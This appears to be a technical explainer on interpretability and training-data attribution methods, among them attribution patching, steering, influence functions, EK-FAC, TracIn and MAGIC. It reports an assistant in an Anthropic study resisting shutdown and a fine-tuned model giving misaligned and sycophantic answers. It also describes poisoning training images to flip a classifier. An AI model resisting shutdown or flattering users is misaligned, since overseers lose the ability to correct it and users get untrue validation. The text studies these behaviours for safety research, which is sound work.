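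The directions don't have to be at right angles, so there can be far more latents than entries in the vector. Many latents match a concept that people can name. But the rebuilt vector is only approximate, so part of the model's computation ends up in an error term that the latents don't capture. In 2024, Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models.

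In late 2026 several researchers argued for going back to neurons. A neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream, so a negative activation adds the opposite of a positive one and may have a different job. Each sign of a neuron's activation is called a "neuron pole". Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimated from preliminary audits of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. The 90% is rough, as Cammarata says, because it depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single job. Cammarata also thinks that many jobs that look unrelated grew out of one another. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

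*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic, covers what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model is active for questions about two seemingly unrelated topics, a password-cracking tool and the Bible. In both cases it raises the probability of "John", for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

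The evidence closest to importance scores comes from *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers scored the neurons of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on sentence pairs like the one about parents, kept the top scorers and mean-ablated the others. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved almost all of φ, making the circuit as compact as one built from autoencoder latents. Earlier comparisons had favoured latents partly because they treated the entries of the MLP's output vector as neurons, although each entry is a mixture of neurons. Circuits built from those entries had to be about 100 times larger.

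A model as a whole may depend on many neurons even when the list for one behaviour is short. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching off the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations in another Qwen model raised its loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Nobody could inspect that many by hand, so an investigator would need scores to decide which neurons to look at, even if all of them were perfectly readable.

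The best unit to score may also depend on the part of the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects concepts to share space in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the MLP neurons. If that is right, learned directions would still be useful for the residual stream. For MLPs, neurons seem good enough for some safety work and need no extra training. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that steering a model with neurons works about as well as with trained methods, and that neurons help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

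### Finding the latents behind harmful answers

Dupre la Tour and Mossing scored latents in an emergently misaligned model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information. OpenAI researchers had earlier compared such a model with its well-behaved counterpart and picked out the latents whose activations differed most. But a latent can become more active without causing the harmful answers. The new method scores each latent by its estimated effect on a particular answer and needs only the misaligned model.

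The behaviour measure is the loss L on a given answer, which is minus the logarithm of the answer's probability. A latent helped to cause the answer if removing it would raise the loss. "Removing" means mean ablation along one direction. If a is the activation vector at a token of the prompt, ā is the average activation over many prompts and d is the latent's direction, the method asks what happens to L when a · d changes to ā · d. An exact answer takes one run per latent, and OpenAI's autoencoders typically have 2 million. With g as the gradient of L with respect to a, the first-order estimate is

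score = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

The factor g · d is negative if increasing the latent's activation would make the answer more likely. The other factor is positive if the latent is more active than usual. The minus sign is there because removing the latent moves its activation in the opposite direction, back towards the average.

| Gradient along the latent | Activation | Average | Score | Predicted effect of moving the latent to its average |
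|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 3 | 1 | 0.4 | The answer becomes less likely |
| 0.2 | 3 | 1 | −0.4 | The answer becomes more likely |
| −0.2 | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | The answer becomes more likely |
| −0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | None |

A loss increase of 0.4 multiplies the answer's probability by e^−0.4, or about 0.67. In the last row, the model is as sensitive to the latent as in the first, but the latent is at its usual level, so it contributed nothing. A latent can't have caused an answer that someone else wrote, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend scoring answers that the model itself produced.

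As a simplification, the formula uses the projection a · d instead of the activation that the autoencoder calculates for the latent. A latent's score can therefore include part of the contribution of other latents whose directions overlap with its own. In the example with two directions, the vector (2.2, 1.6) has a projection of 2.6 on (0.6, 0.8), although that latent's activation is only 2. The extra 0.6 comes from the other latent.

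Many latents raise the probability of any fluent answer. To cancel out this effect, the researchers used prompts to which the model sometimes gave an aligned answer and sometimes a misaligned one. They scored each latent on both answers and averaged the difference over the prompt's tokens and over 35 such pairs. The activations on the prompt are the same whichever answer follows, so the difference comes entirely from the gradients. This difference estimates how much the latent shifted the odds from the aligned answer to the misaligned one. A latent that becomes active only while the model is writing its answer would score zero, because the average covers only the prompt's tokens.

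They kept the 100 latents with the largest differences. Several had directions close to those of words such as "outrage", "fraudulent" and "immoral". As a separate causal check, they steered with each latent, which means shifting a model's activations along the latent's direction while the model writes new answers. They subtracted the direction from the misaligned model's activations to test whether suppressing the latent made it behave better, and added the direction to a separate, aligned model's activations to test whether that model behaved worse. GPT-5 graded the answers.

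Many of the 100 latents could steer a model towards or away from misalignment. Fewer of the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the two models could do so, and their average effect was smaller. A second case study gave the same result, using 148 pairs of answers from a model that sometimes wrongly validated a simulated user's beliefs.

This comparison is somewhat biased towards the new score. The gradient measures how the output responds to a small push along the latent, and steering is a larger push, whereas an activation difference contains no information about the output. The steering results are still useful evidence, because they come from newly written answers and do not depend on the linear approximation.

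The same latent ranked first in both studies. Of all the latents tested, it was also the most effective for steering towards either behaviour, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The first figure is presumably in percentage points, since the aligned model showed no misaligned behaviour before steering. The texts that activated this latent most were long, emotional political arguments, and steering with it produced aggressive and incendiary answers, so the researchers called it the "provocative" feature. They were surprised that one latent could produce two such different faults.

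The name "provocative" is less certain than the effect. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 ways of checking such labels and found that only five passed two simple sanity checks. Suppose a neuron is active for pictures of dogs and cats but not for a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. "Animal" and "pet" both fit every picture that activates it, so a check limited to the most activating inputs can't distinguish the two labels. "Provocative" could be too broad in the same way. The steered answers support the label, but that evidence comes from the model's outputs, which these sanity checks do not cover.

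### When the linear estimate fails

The estimate assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant between the current activation and its replacement. It fails if the gradient is taken on a flat part of the function, as with the saturated ramp in the discussion of integrated gradients, or if the change is large enough to reach a region with a different slope.

Attention has both problems. A head gives each earlier token a weight between 0 and 1, which follows an S-shaped curve as the token's match score rises. At a weight of 0.01 the curve is almost flat, with a slope of 0.0099. If patching raises the match score by 6, a linear estimate from that slope gives a weight of about 0.07, but the true weight is about 0.80. *AtP\** (2024) corrects this error by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the linear estimate only for the rest of the network.

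Other repairs deal with curvature anywhere between the component and the output. Suppose φ = a² and patching raises a from 1 to 3. The true effect is 9 − 1 = 8, but the slope at 1 is 2, so the first-order estimate is 2 × 2 = 4. There are at least two ways to recover the missing 4:

- Use the slope halfway, at a = 2, which is 4 and gives 4 × 2 = 8. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found that midpoint gradients came close to the exact effects in its own tests.
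- Add a second-order term, ½ × curvature × δ². The curvature of a² is 2, so the term is ½ × 2 × 4 = 4.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) developed the second-order correction, which takes one extra backward pass per component. When the change δ is large, they split it into several steps and correct each one. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

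| Model and task | First-order estimate | Second-order, one step | Second-order, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing a name | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, choosing a name | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia 410M, choosing a name | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, recalling a fact | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |

On the Pythia model, the change in activations was so large that a single correction overshot and increased the error. For factual recall, most of the error remained even with five steps.

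Dividing the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate gives a warning score, which is 4/4 = 1 for a². On the Pythia model, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. However, it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged estimates were wrong by that much. In GPT-2, one attention head had the 7th largest true effect but ranked 27th by the first-order estimate, which was 4.4 times too small. The head's warning score was 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

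Zhang and Wang conclude that local repairs can't be enough, because most of the error arises later in the network. They found that the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the component, and almost uncorrelated with it. But they left the attention repair out of their error comparison, so it doesn't show how well that repair works on the cases it was designed for.

Internal components can also be scored with integrated gradients, applied to activations instead of inputs, or with RelP, which holds attention weights and some other nonlinear factors fixed during the backward pass. Arora and colleagues found that RelP outperformed integrated gradients in almost all their settings, using one backward pass instead of ten.

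It is harder to say how often the estimate is too large or too small. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and exact effects for connections between components and found a weak fit, with an R² of 0.27. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.53, which the paper takes to suggest that the estimates are about twice as large as they should be. But an R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, which would give a fitted line a slope of about 0.52 even if both sets of scores had the same spread. Most of the mismatch may therefore be scatter in both directions.

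Underestimates are the more serious risk in the OpenAI study. Dupre la Tour and Mossing used the plain first-order score to choose 100 latents from a very large set. Steering can show that a chosen latent scored too high, but it can't recover one that was left out because its score was too low.

### What steering says about an unsteered answer

Steering is a stronger test than showing that a concept can be read from a model's activations because, as *Representation Without Control* (2026) points out, information can be present there without influencing the model's choices. But successful steering shows what a latent can do when its activation is altered, which may differ from what it did in the original answer.

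Suppose a model gives a harmful answer whenever x + y is greater than 2, where x and y are the activations of two latents that both average 0. On one prompt x = 3 and y = 0, so x alone caused the harmful answer. Subtracting 2 from y still prevents that answer, because it lowers the total to 1. In an aligned model with x = 0, adding 3 to y produces a harmful answer. The latent y therefore passes both steering tests even though it didn't cause the original answer. Its attribution score is correctly 0, because the score multiplies the gradient by the activation's distance from its average, and y was at its average. A latent that both scores highly and steers well is therefore a better candidate for the cause than one that does only one of these.

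The strength of the steering matters too. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested steering vectors that made models perform a task, such as translating English to Spanish, after examples with scrambled answers. They compared each vector with the change in activations that correct examples produce at the same place.

| | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
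|---|---|---|
| Size of the steering vector, relative to the natural change | 77 times | 26 times |
| Effect at full strength | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| Effect at the size of the natural change | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Effect of patching in the natural activation at that layer | 0.01 | −0.02 |

An effect of 1 means the vector gained as much as patching in the natural activations at that layer and every later one. The vectors worked only at sizes far beyond those the prompts produced, so they did not recreate the model's usual way of reaching the answer at that layer. In Qwen, several other vectors of the same size did as well as the intended one or better. These results cover one task and one layer per model, and the researchers chose both for their strong steering effects. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) raises the related problem that behaviour alone may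 not determine a unique steering direction.

Shih and colleagues also describe an edit that did reveal the model's normal computation. They trained models to write down a running state while applying a series of moves, then changed the internal representation of one written state without changing the text. In the main model, the next state followed from the edited value 80% of the time on one version of the task and 91% on another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed to match. This is much stronger evidence than a changed answer, but it requires knowing what the later steps should do with the edited value, and nobody knows this for "provocative".

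An investigator could test the OpenAI latents more directly by running the ablations whose effects the score only estimates. Setting each of the 100 shortlisted latents to its average, one at a time, on each of the 70 answers from the first case study would take 7,000 runs. These would measure the effect on the original answers, at activation levels that occur naturally. A latent with a close substitute could still show no effect, as each trigger phrase did under occlusion, so the investigator would also have to ablate similar latents together.

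## Influence functions and other scores for training examples

Ablating a latent can show that it helped to produce a harmful answer, but not how the model learned to give such answers. An investigator who wants to keep the behaviour out of the next model has to look at the training data, and so needs scores for training examples.

### The leave-one-out effect

The most direct test is to train the model again without one example z:

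leave-one-out effect = φ(model trained without z) − φ(model trained on all the data)

Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose with probability 0.30, and retraining without one forum post lowers this to 0.25. The post's leave-one-out effect is −0.05.

Retraining the model without each example in turn would take too long for a large dataset. With ten million examples and one day per training run, the runs would take about 27,000 years one after another. Training also involves random choices, such as the initial parameters and the order of the data, so two models trained on identical data differ. This difference can hide the effect of a single example unless the investigator averages over several runs.

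### A formula in place of retraining

An influence function estimates the effect from the trained model alone. The estimate is based on how the parameters respond to a tiny change in one example's weight. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it into deep learning.

Let R be the average loss over n training examples, and let L(z) be the loss on example z. Training finds the parameters that minimise R. Giving z an extra weight ε means minimising R + εL(z) instead. Every example starts with a weight of 1/n, so ε = −1/n removes z and ε = 1/n adds a second copy of it. The derivation has four steps:

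1. At the original minimum, the gradient of R is zero.
2. The extra weight moves the minimum by a small amount Δ. At the new minimum, the gradient of R plus ε times the gradient of L(z) is zero.
3. Over a short distance, the gradient of R grows from zero to about HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R. So HΔ + ε∇L(z) ≈ 0, which gives Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇L(z).
4. This move changes φ by about ∇φ · Δ.

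Dividing by ε gives the score:

score of z = −∇φ · H⁻¹∇L(z)

A positive score means that the example raises φ. The predicted leave-one-out effect is −score/n.

The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the other examples resist a change in the parameters. Suppose a model has two parameters, the curvature of R is 2 along the first and 0.1 along the second, and an example pushes each upwards with a force of 1. If φ rises at a rate of 1 with each parameter, the first contributes 1/2 to the score and the second contributes 1/0.1 = 10. The example can move the second parameter much further because the rest of the data hardly constrains it.

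### Removing a number from a mean

A simple example is a model with one parameter θ, fitted to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10. With the loss ½(x − θ)² for each number x, training sets θ to the mean, 4. Let φ be θ, so its gradient is 1. The Hessian is also 1, and the gradient of the loss on 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. The score of 10 is therefore −1 × 1 × (−6) = 6, and the formula predicts that removing it will change the mean by −6/4 = −1.5. The mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the real change is −2.

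| Number removed | Score | Predicted change in the mean | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | +0.75 | +1.00 |
| 2 | −2 | +0.50 | +0.67 |
| 3 | −1 | +0.25 | +0.33 |
| 10 | 6 | −1.50 | −2.00 |

The ranking is right, but every prediction is a quarter too small in magnitude. The error comes from step 3, which uses the Hessian of all four examples, including the one being removed. Each example contributes 1/4 to the curvature, so removing one leaves 3/4, and dividing by that gives the correct change: −1.5 / 0.75 = −2. Koh and Liang's derivation includes this correction at first, then drops it because it is negligible when ε is tiny.

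When we remove one of n numbers, the true change in their mean is n/(n − 1) times the prediction, so with a thousand numbers the error is 0.1%. The error can be larger when we remove a large group. If we remove both 3 and 10, the formula predicts that the mean will fall by 1.25, but it falls by 2.5.

Papers differ on the sign of the score. Koh and Liang take φ to be the loss on a test example, so their positive scores mark examples that made the prediction worse. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) reverses the sign, so removing a positively scored example should lower the model's confidence. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) scores the effect of removing an example, so a positive score marks an example whose presence lowers φ. Someone who misreads the sign could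 delete the examples that reduced a harmful behaviour.

### From the mean to a neural network

A Hessian has one entry for every pair of parameters, so a network with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries. The time to invert it grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Koh and Liang avoided writing the matrix down by approximating H⁻¹∇φ through repeated multiplication of the Hessian by a vector. Each multiplication takes about as long per training example as computing a gradient. This is done once for each φ. Scoring a training example then takes only its own gradient and one dot product.

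In one test, Koh and Liang planted a fault in a model that predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital. The data covered about 20,000 patients, including 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who hadn't, so that three of the remaining four had returned, and the model then misjudged many children in the test set. The model's coefficients did not reveal the problem, since 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one for being a child. But when φ was the loss on one misjudged child, the four children in the training data had scores 30–40 times as large as the next most influential patients. This was a favourable case, because the model was a logistic regression, whose loss has a single minimum.

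An attacker can use the same mathematics. Koh and Liang used it to alter training images in ways that people could not see. For each test image that a dog-or-fish classifier had labelled correctly, they tried to reverse the answer by altering just one of the 1,800 training images, and they succeeded for 57% of these test images. They retrained only the network's top layer.

Neural networks do not satisfy the assumptions behind the formula. Many parameter settings may fit the data equally well, and developers usually stop training before reaching any minimum. The curvature can then be zero or negative in some directions, so the inverse Hessian may not exist. The usual remedy, damping, adds a constant λ to every curvature. In the two-parameter example, λ = 0.1 changes the contributions from 0.5 and 10 to about 0.48 and 5.

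Damping also changes what the score estimates. The scores for a network match leave-one-out retraining poorly. They are closer to the result of training further from the current parameters with more weight on z, and with a penalty for moving far from those parameters or changing the model's outputs on other data. In the comments on *Influence functions*, an online explanation of the method, a reader asked why that result should matter to someone who wants to know what the model relied on. The reply was that the method would miss data that set off a sudden change earlier in training, but still gives useful information about generalisation.

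### EK-FAC

Koh and Liang's approach can take thousands of steps for each φ, which is too slow for a large language model. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) replaces the Hessian with an approximation that is easy to invert. Researchers fit this approximation once per model and reuse it for every φ.

The approximation starts from the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which treats the network's outputs as a linear function of its parameters near their trained values and never has negative curvature. It then ignores interactions between layers, which leaves one block of the matrix per layer. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its block still has 16 trillion entries.

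The next simplification uses the fact that the gradient for each weight in the layer is the activation a at the weight's input times the gradient s at its output. The block therefore consists of averages of products of a's and s's. If activations and output gradients were independent, each average would split into the product of an average over a's and an average over s's. EK-FAC uses this to build two small matrices, with 1 million and 16 million entries, which together define 4 million directions in which to measure curvature.

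The "eigenvalue correction" reduces the error from assuming independence. Suppose a and s are both 2 on half of the examples and both 0 on the rest. Then a² and s² each average 2, so independence would imply a curvature of 2 × 2 = 4. The true average of (as)² is 8, because a and s are large on the same examples. EK-FAC keeps the directions from the small matrices but measures the curvature along each one directly, which gives 8.

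### The 2023 study of models with up to 52 billion parameters

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used EK-FAC at Anthropic on four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters, whereas earlier work had applied influence functions to models with at most 300 million. They defined φ as the log-probability of a given reply to a given prompt, and scored 512-token passages of pretraining text.

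Once the Hessian was tractable, computing the training gradients became the bottleneck. Computing one for every passage would have taken as much computation as pretraining the model, and a naive search would have repeated this for each reply. The researchers tried preselecting 10,000 passages that shared words with the prompt and reply, but this could miss passages related only in meaning. For most of the work, they instead compressed the vectors for many replies to fit them in memory together, and compared each training gradient with all of them at once. This let them search at least 10 million passages, still a fraction of the corpus.

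In one of the replies, an AI assistant refused a user's request to consent to being shut down, saying, "I would prefer to continue existing and learning." For the 810-million-parameter model, the most influential passages included one about Anglican bishops in colonial America and one about an Israeli coalition government. They shared words such as "existing" and "continue" with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage was science fiction in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, enjoys working with people and seems lonely. Another influential passage described a man close to death in a desert.

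Other prompts showed the same shift from shared words to shared themes. For a word problem about selling clips, the influential training text was a legal text about lift clips in the smallest model and worked mathematics in the largest. When the researchers translated the shutdown exchange into Korean and Turkish, the English passages that had influenced the original had almost no influence on the translations in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size.

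Grosse and colleagues took these results as weak evidence that the assistant was imitating characters and descriptions in its training data rather than planning for its own survival. They found no passages about complex plans among the most influential ones. But they acknowledged that if a model had learned to plan from a great many examples, those examples might all rank too low to be noticed. Such a ranking is therefore better at finding evidence of imitation than of planning. They also computed the scores on pretrained models smaller than the one behind the assistant, so the scores could suggest how a model learned to produce such a reply, but not why the assistant tended to give it after fine-tuning.

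The influence on a typical reply was spread across many training passages. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12–52% of the total positive influence, depending on the reply. An influence score of 1 means that adding a copy of the passage would multiply the reply's probability by about 2.7. In the eight cases plotted for the largest model, no passage scored that high.

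Word order had a surprisingly strong effect. The researchers made up a fact, that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and scored artificial training sentences by their influence on the model's completion of it. Sentences that gave the office before the name had high scores. Sentences that gave the name first scored much lower, and deleting the office from them made no further difference. Their remaining influence seemed to come from the name. Because the scores describe small changes around the final parameters, a full training run might still teach the model the fact from sentences that give the name first.

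### Following the effect through training

Influence functions use only the final parameters, whereas TracIn, which Pruthi and co-workers published in 2020, estimates a training example's effect over the course of training. A training step on z with learning rate η changes the parameters by −η∇L(z), so it changes φ by about −η∇φ · ∇L(z). TracIn sums these changes, in practice over a few saved copies of the model (checkpoints). It measures gradient similarity and needs no Hessian.

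The price is the assumption that whatever a step changes stays changed. Suppose we fit the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 with a learning rate of 0.1, starting at 4 and taking 100 steps. At each step, the number 10 pushes the estimate up by 0.1 × ¼ × 6 = 0.15, and the other three numbers push it back. TracIn would give the number 10 a total of 100 × 0.15 = 15. But each later step undoes a tenth of any displacement, so what survives to the end is

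0.15 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) ≈ 1.5

which matches the influence function. The exaggeration is the same for all four numbers, so it doesn't affect their ranking. In a network it varies with the curvature in each direction, and the ranking can change.

Unrolling, which tracks how later steps alter each push, does not require training to reach a minimum. If we stop after 10 steps, the surviving total is 0.98 instead of 1.5. Exact unrolling used to require storing every intermediate state of the model, and Bae and colleagues knew of no one who had done this for a model with more than 300,000 parameters. Their method, SOURCE, divides training into segments and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each, and they needed only six checkpoints.

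In a segment of K steps, SOURCE replaces the factor 1/c for a direction of curvature c with

(1 − e^(−ηKc)) / c

With ηK = 10, the factors for curvatures of 2 and 0.1 are 0.5 and 6.3, compared with 0.5 and 10 for an undamped influence function. The second factor is smaller because training hasn't lasted long enough for the example to have its full effect in the flatter direction. Damping with λ = 1/(ηK) = 0.1 gives similar values, 0.48 and 5, and Bae and colleagues show that a damped influence function is roughly SOURCE with one segment. With more segments, an investigator can separate pretraining from fine-tuning. An ordinary influence function can't do this, because it assumes that the final parameters are optimal for both datasets.

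MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) follows every step of a training run. It computes the metagradient, the rate at which the final φ changes with the weight of each example, by working backwards from the last training step. At each step it updates a single vector that records how φ depends on the model's current state, and uses that vector to score the examples in the batch. It stores a few states and recomputes the rest, so the calculation for one φ takes three to five times as long as training. Training has to be "smooth", meaning that small changes in the weights of examples change the metagradient only slightly. Standard training often isn't smooth and may need adjusting first.

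MAGIC computes the derivative exactly, but using it to predict the effect of a removal is still an extrapolation. With enough training steps, MAGIC would also predict that removing 10 from the four numbers changes the mean by −1.5. Its advantage is in neural networks, where other methods extrapolate from an approximate derivative. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains that one metagradient gives a prediction for the removal of any subset of the data.

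MAGIC fixes the initial parameters and the order of the data, so it estimates how this particular model would have differed if its training data had been changed. Most other methods estimate the average effect over newly trained models. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) warns that MAGIC's rankings may not carry over to a run with a different random seed. An auditor investigating one deployed chatbot needs the estimate for that particular run, while a developer choosing what to delete before training a successor would do better with the average.

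### Learning from many retrained models

Datamodels, which Ilyas and co-workers proposed in 2022, estimate the effects of training examples through experiments instead of formulas about training. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, then fit a weighted sum that predicts a model's output based on which examples it was trained on. ContextCite does the same with the sentences of a prompt, but each observation used in its fit requires only a run of the finished model, while datamodels require a training run. The fit assumes that the effects of examples roughly add up, but not that training reached a minimum or that the loss is smooth.

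Shapley values for data use training examples as the players. As with the interchangeable trigger phrases, they assign credit to duplicate examples whose leave-one-out effects are zero. Computing them again requires a large number of training runs.

TRAK aims to estimate the same quantity as datamodels with far less retraining. It treats the network as linear in its parameters near their trained values, compresses each example's gradient by random projection, and averages the results over a few models or checkpoints. According to *TRAK* (2023), the model must be differentiable, and how well the method works depends on how well the linear approximation fits.

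### Cost and target

| Method | Main cost | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | At least one training run per example | Effect of removing the example |
| Datamodels | Many training runs on random subsets | Average effect of including the example in such a subset |
| Shapley values for data | Many training runs on subsets of all sizes | Average contribution over subsets of every size |
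| TracIn | One gradient per example at each checkpoint | Sum of the immediate effects of training on the example |
| Influence function with EK-FAC | One fit of the Hessian, then one gradient per example | Effect of a small change in weight, close to the final parameters |
| TRAK | One gradient per example for each model it averages | Average effect on newly trained models |
| SOURCE | As for EK-FAC, times the number of checkpoints | Average effect over the course of training |
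| MAGIC | Three to five training runs per φ | Effect of a small change in weight on this particular run |

The fastest method depends on how many behaviours are being investigated. For a single test image and a small image classifier, Ilyas and Engstrom needed 15 minutes on one processor with MAGIC, while TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. MAGIC's compute time grows in proportion to the number of test images but that of the other two stays roughly constant, so they would become faster somewhere between 20 and 100 images.

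*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer et al., 2026) estimates how training on the model's own output would affect its loss on the training data, rather than how training on the data affects the output. The method adjusts the model to make a generated text more likely, separately adjusts it to make the text less likely, and measures how the loss on each training example changes. For one small step in each direction, the difference between the two losses is proportional to the dot product of the gradients for the generated text and the training example. The method therefore gives a gradient-similarity score without computing a gradient for every training example.

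How much compute a score needs and what it is meant to measure do not show whether it is accurate. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites evidence that influence estimates for language models can match the effects of changing the data only weakly. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make.

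### Which part of the example

A high score for a training image does not show what the model learned from it. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) also score the features of training images. Their method starts with the cosine similarity between the gradient of the loss on a training image and the gradient of the loss on a test image. It then takes the gradient of that similarity with respect to each pixel of the training image and smooths the result with SmoothGrad.

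The paper illustrates the goal with a linear model that has to learn y = x₁ + x₂. Only one training example, with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = c, contains any information about x₂, because x₂ is 0 in all the others. If c = 2 and training includes a penalty of strength 1 on large coefficients, the model predicts 2²/(2² + 1) = 0.8 for a test input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. The whole prediction comes from x₂ in that one training example.

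The heatmap for a training photograph depends on the test image, whereas an ordinary saliency map does not. For one training photograph of a person and a dog, the heatmap highlighted the person when the test image showed a person, and the dog when it showed a dog. These heatmaps are still plain gradients, so they measure sensitivity rather than contribution.

A passage's influence on a language model can be broken down similarly, because the passage's gradient is a sum of one term per token. Grosse and colleagues could therefore split the influence among tokens and see when a single phrase was responsible for most of it. Each term also contains information from the surrounding text, so the token with the highest score may not be the one whose removal would matter most. φ can also be something other than the probability of an answer, and FAR.AI's *Concept Influence* uses a concept inside the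 model instead. However, *Under the Influence* (2026) warns that a training example may score highly because of another feature that tends to occur alongside the one under investigation.

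## Whether training-example scores find the data that mattered

Researchers judge scores for training examples by three standards. The first is whether the scores predict the effect of retraining the model without certain examples. The second is whether they retrieve text relevant to the behaviour. The third is whether they are useful for filtering, so that deleting the top-scoring examples changes the next model more than deleting a random set of the same size.

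A score can correctly predict the effect of removing a training example and still fail to identify the data that caused a behaviour. Suppose ten copies of a forum post taught a chatbot to recommend a dangerous dose. Removing any one copy changes nothing, so a score of zero for each copy correctly predicts the result of retraining without it. But a developer who relied on those scores to filter out the behaviour would leave all ten copies in the data. A keyword search, which uses no model, would find every copy.

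### What the formula estimates in a neural network

The influence formula assumes that training reached a true minimum, that the Hessian there is positive definite (the loss curves upwards in every direction), and that retraining without the example would converge to the same minimum, slightly shifted. These assumptions hold for logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients, but neural networks usually break all three.

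Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the mismatch with leave-one-out retraining into five parts. Two are calculation errors, from treating the model's response as linear and from inverting the Hessian only approximately. The other three change the quantity that the formula estimates:

- Retraining from scratch can end at a different minimum, while the formula describes only the neighbourhood of the current parameters.
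- Damping penalises movement away from the current parameters.
- If training stopped early, retraining for longer also improves the fit to all the other data, which has nothing to do with the removed example.

In several kinds of network, these three gaps were larger than the two errors. For a small language model, the gap from stopping training early was the largest.

The formula approximates a penalised form of further training, which Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function. In the chatbot example, it estimates what the chatbot would recommend if developers made it unlearn one post and kept everything else as close as possible to how it was. An investigator would more naturally ask what the chatbot would recommend if the post had never been in the data.

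For each of several digit classifiers, they removed 20 random images from the training data, one at a time. The table gives the rank correlation between the formula's predicted changes in test loss and three measured results.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Further training from the current parameters | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
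| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With 20 removals, a correlation has to exceed about 0.44 to be distinguishable from zero, and none of the results for retraining from scratch does. The high values in the last column show that the calculation works, but not that it gives the answer an investigator needs, because the target was built to match the formula. Bae and colleagues argue that this answer is good enough for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples.

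*Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion by tracking the parameters over time. Influence functions can predict the effect of briefly fine-tuning on a slightly changed loss, but they become less accurate as fine-tuning continues.

### Retraining is random too

Retraining is also an awkward standard because training is random. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each run as a random draw from a distribution of possible models. The goal is then to predict how removing an example changes that distribution.

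On this view, the poor match between the scores and leave-one-out retraining may be mostly due to noise. Suppose the probability that a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, and removing one post lowers the average by 0.001. An investigator would need about 20,000 runs with the post and 20,000 without it for the difference to be twice its standard error. If removing a large group of posts lowers the average by 0.05, eight runs with the group and eight without it are enough. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that common methods could approximate the distribution of leave-one-out results well, even where they could not predict the result of a single run.

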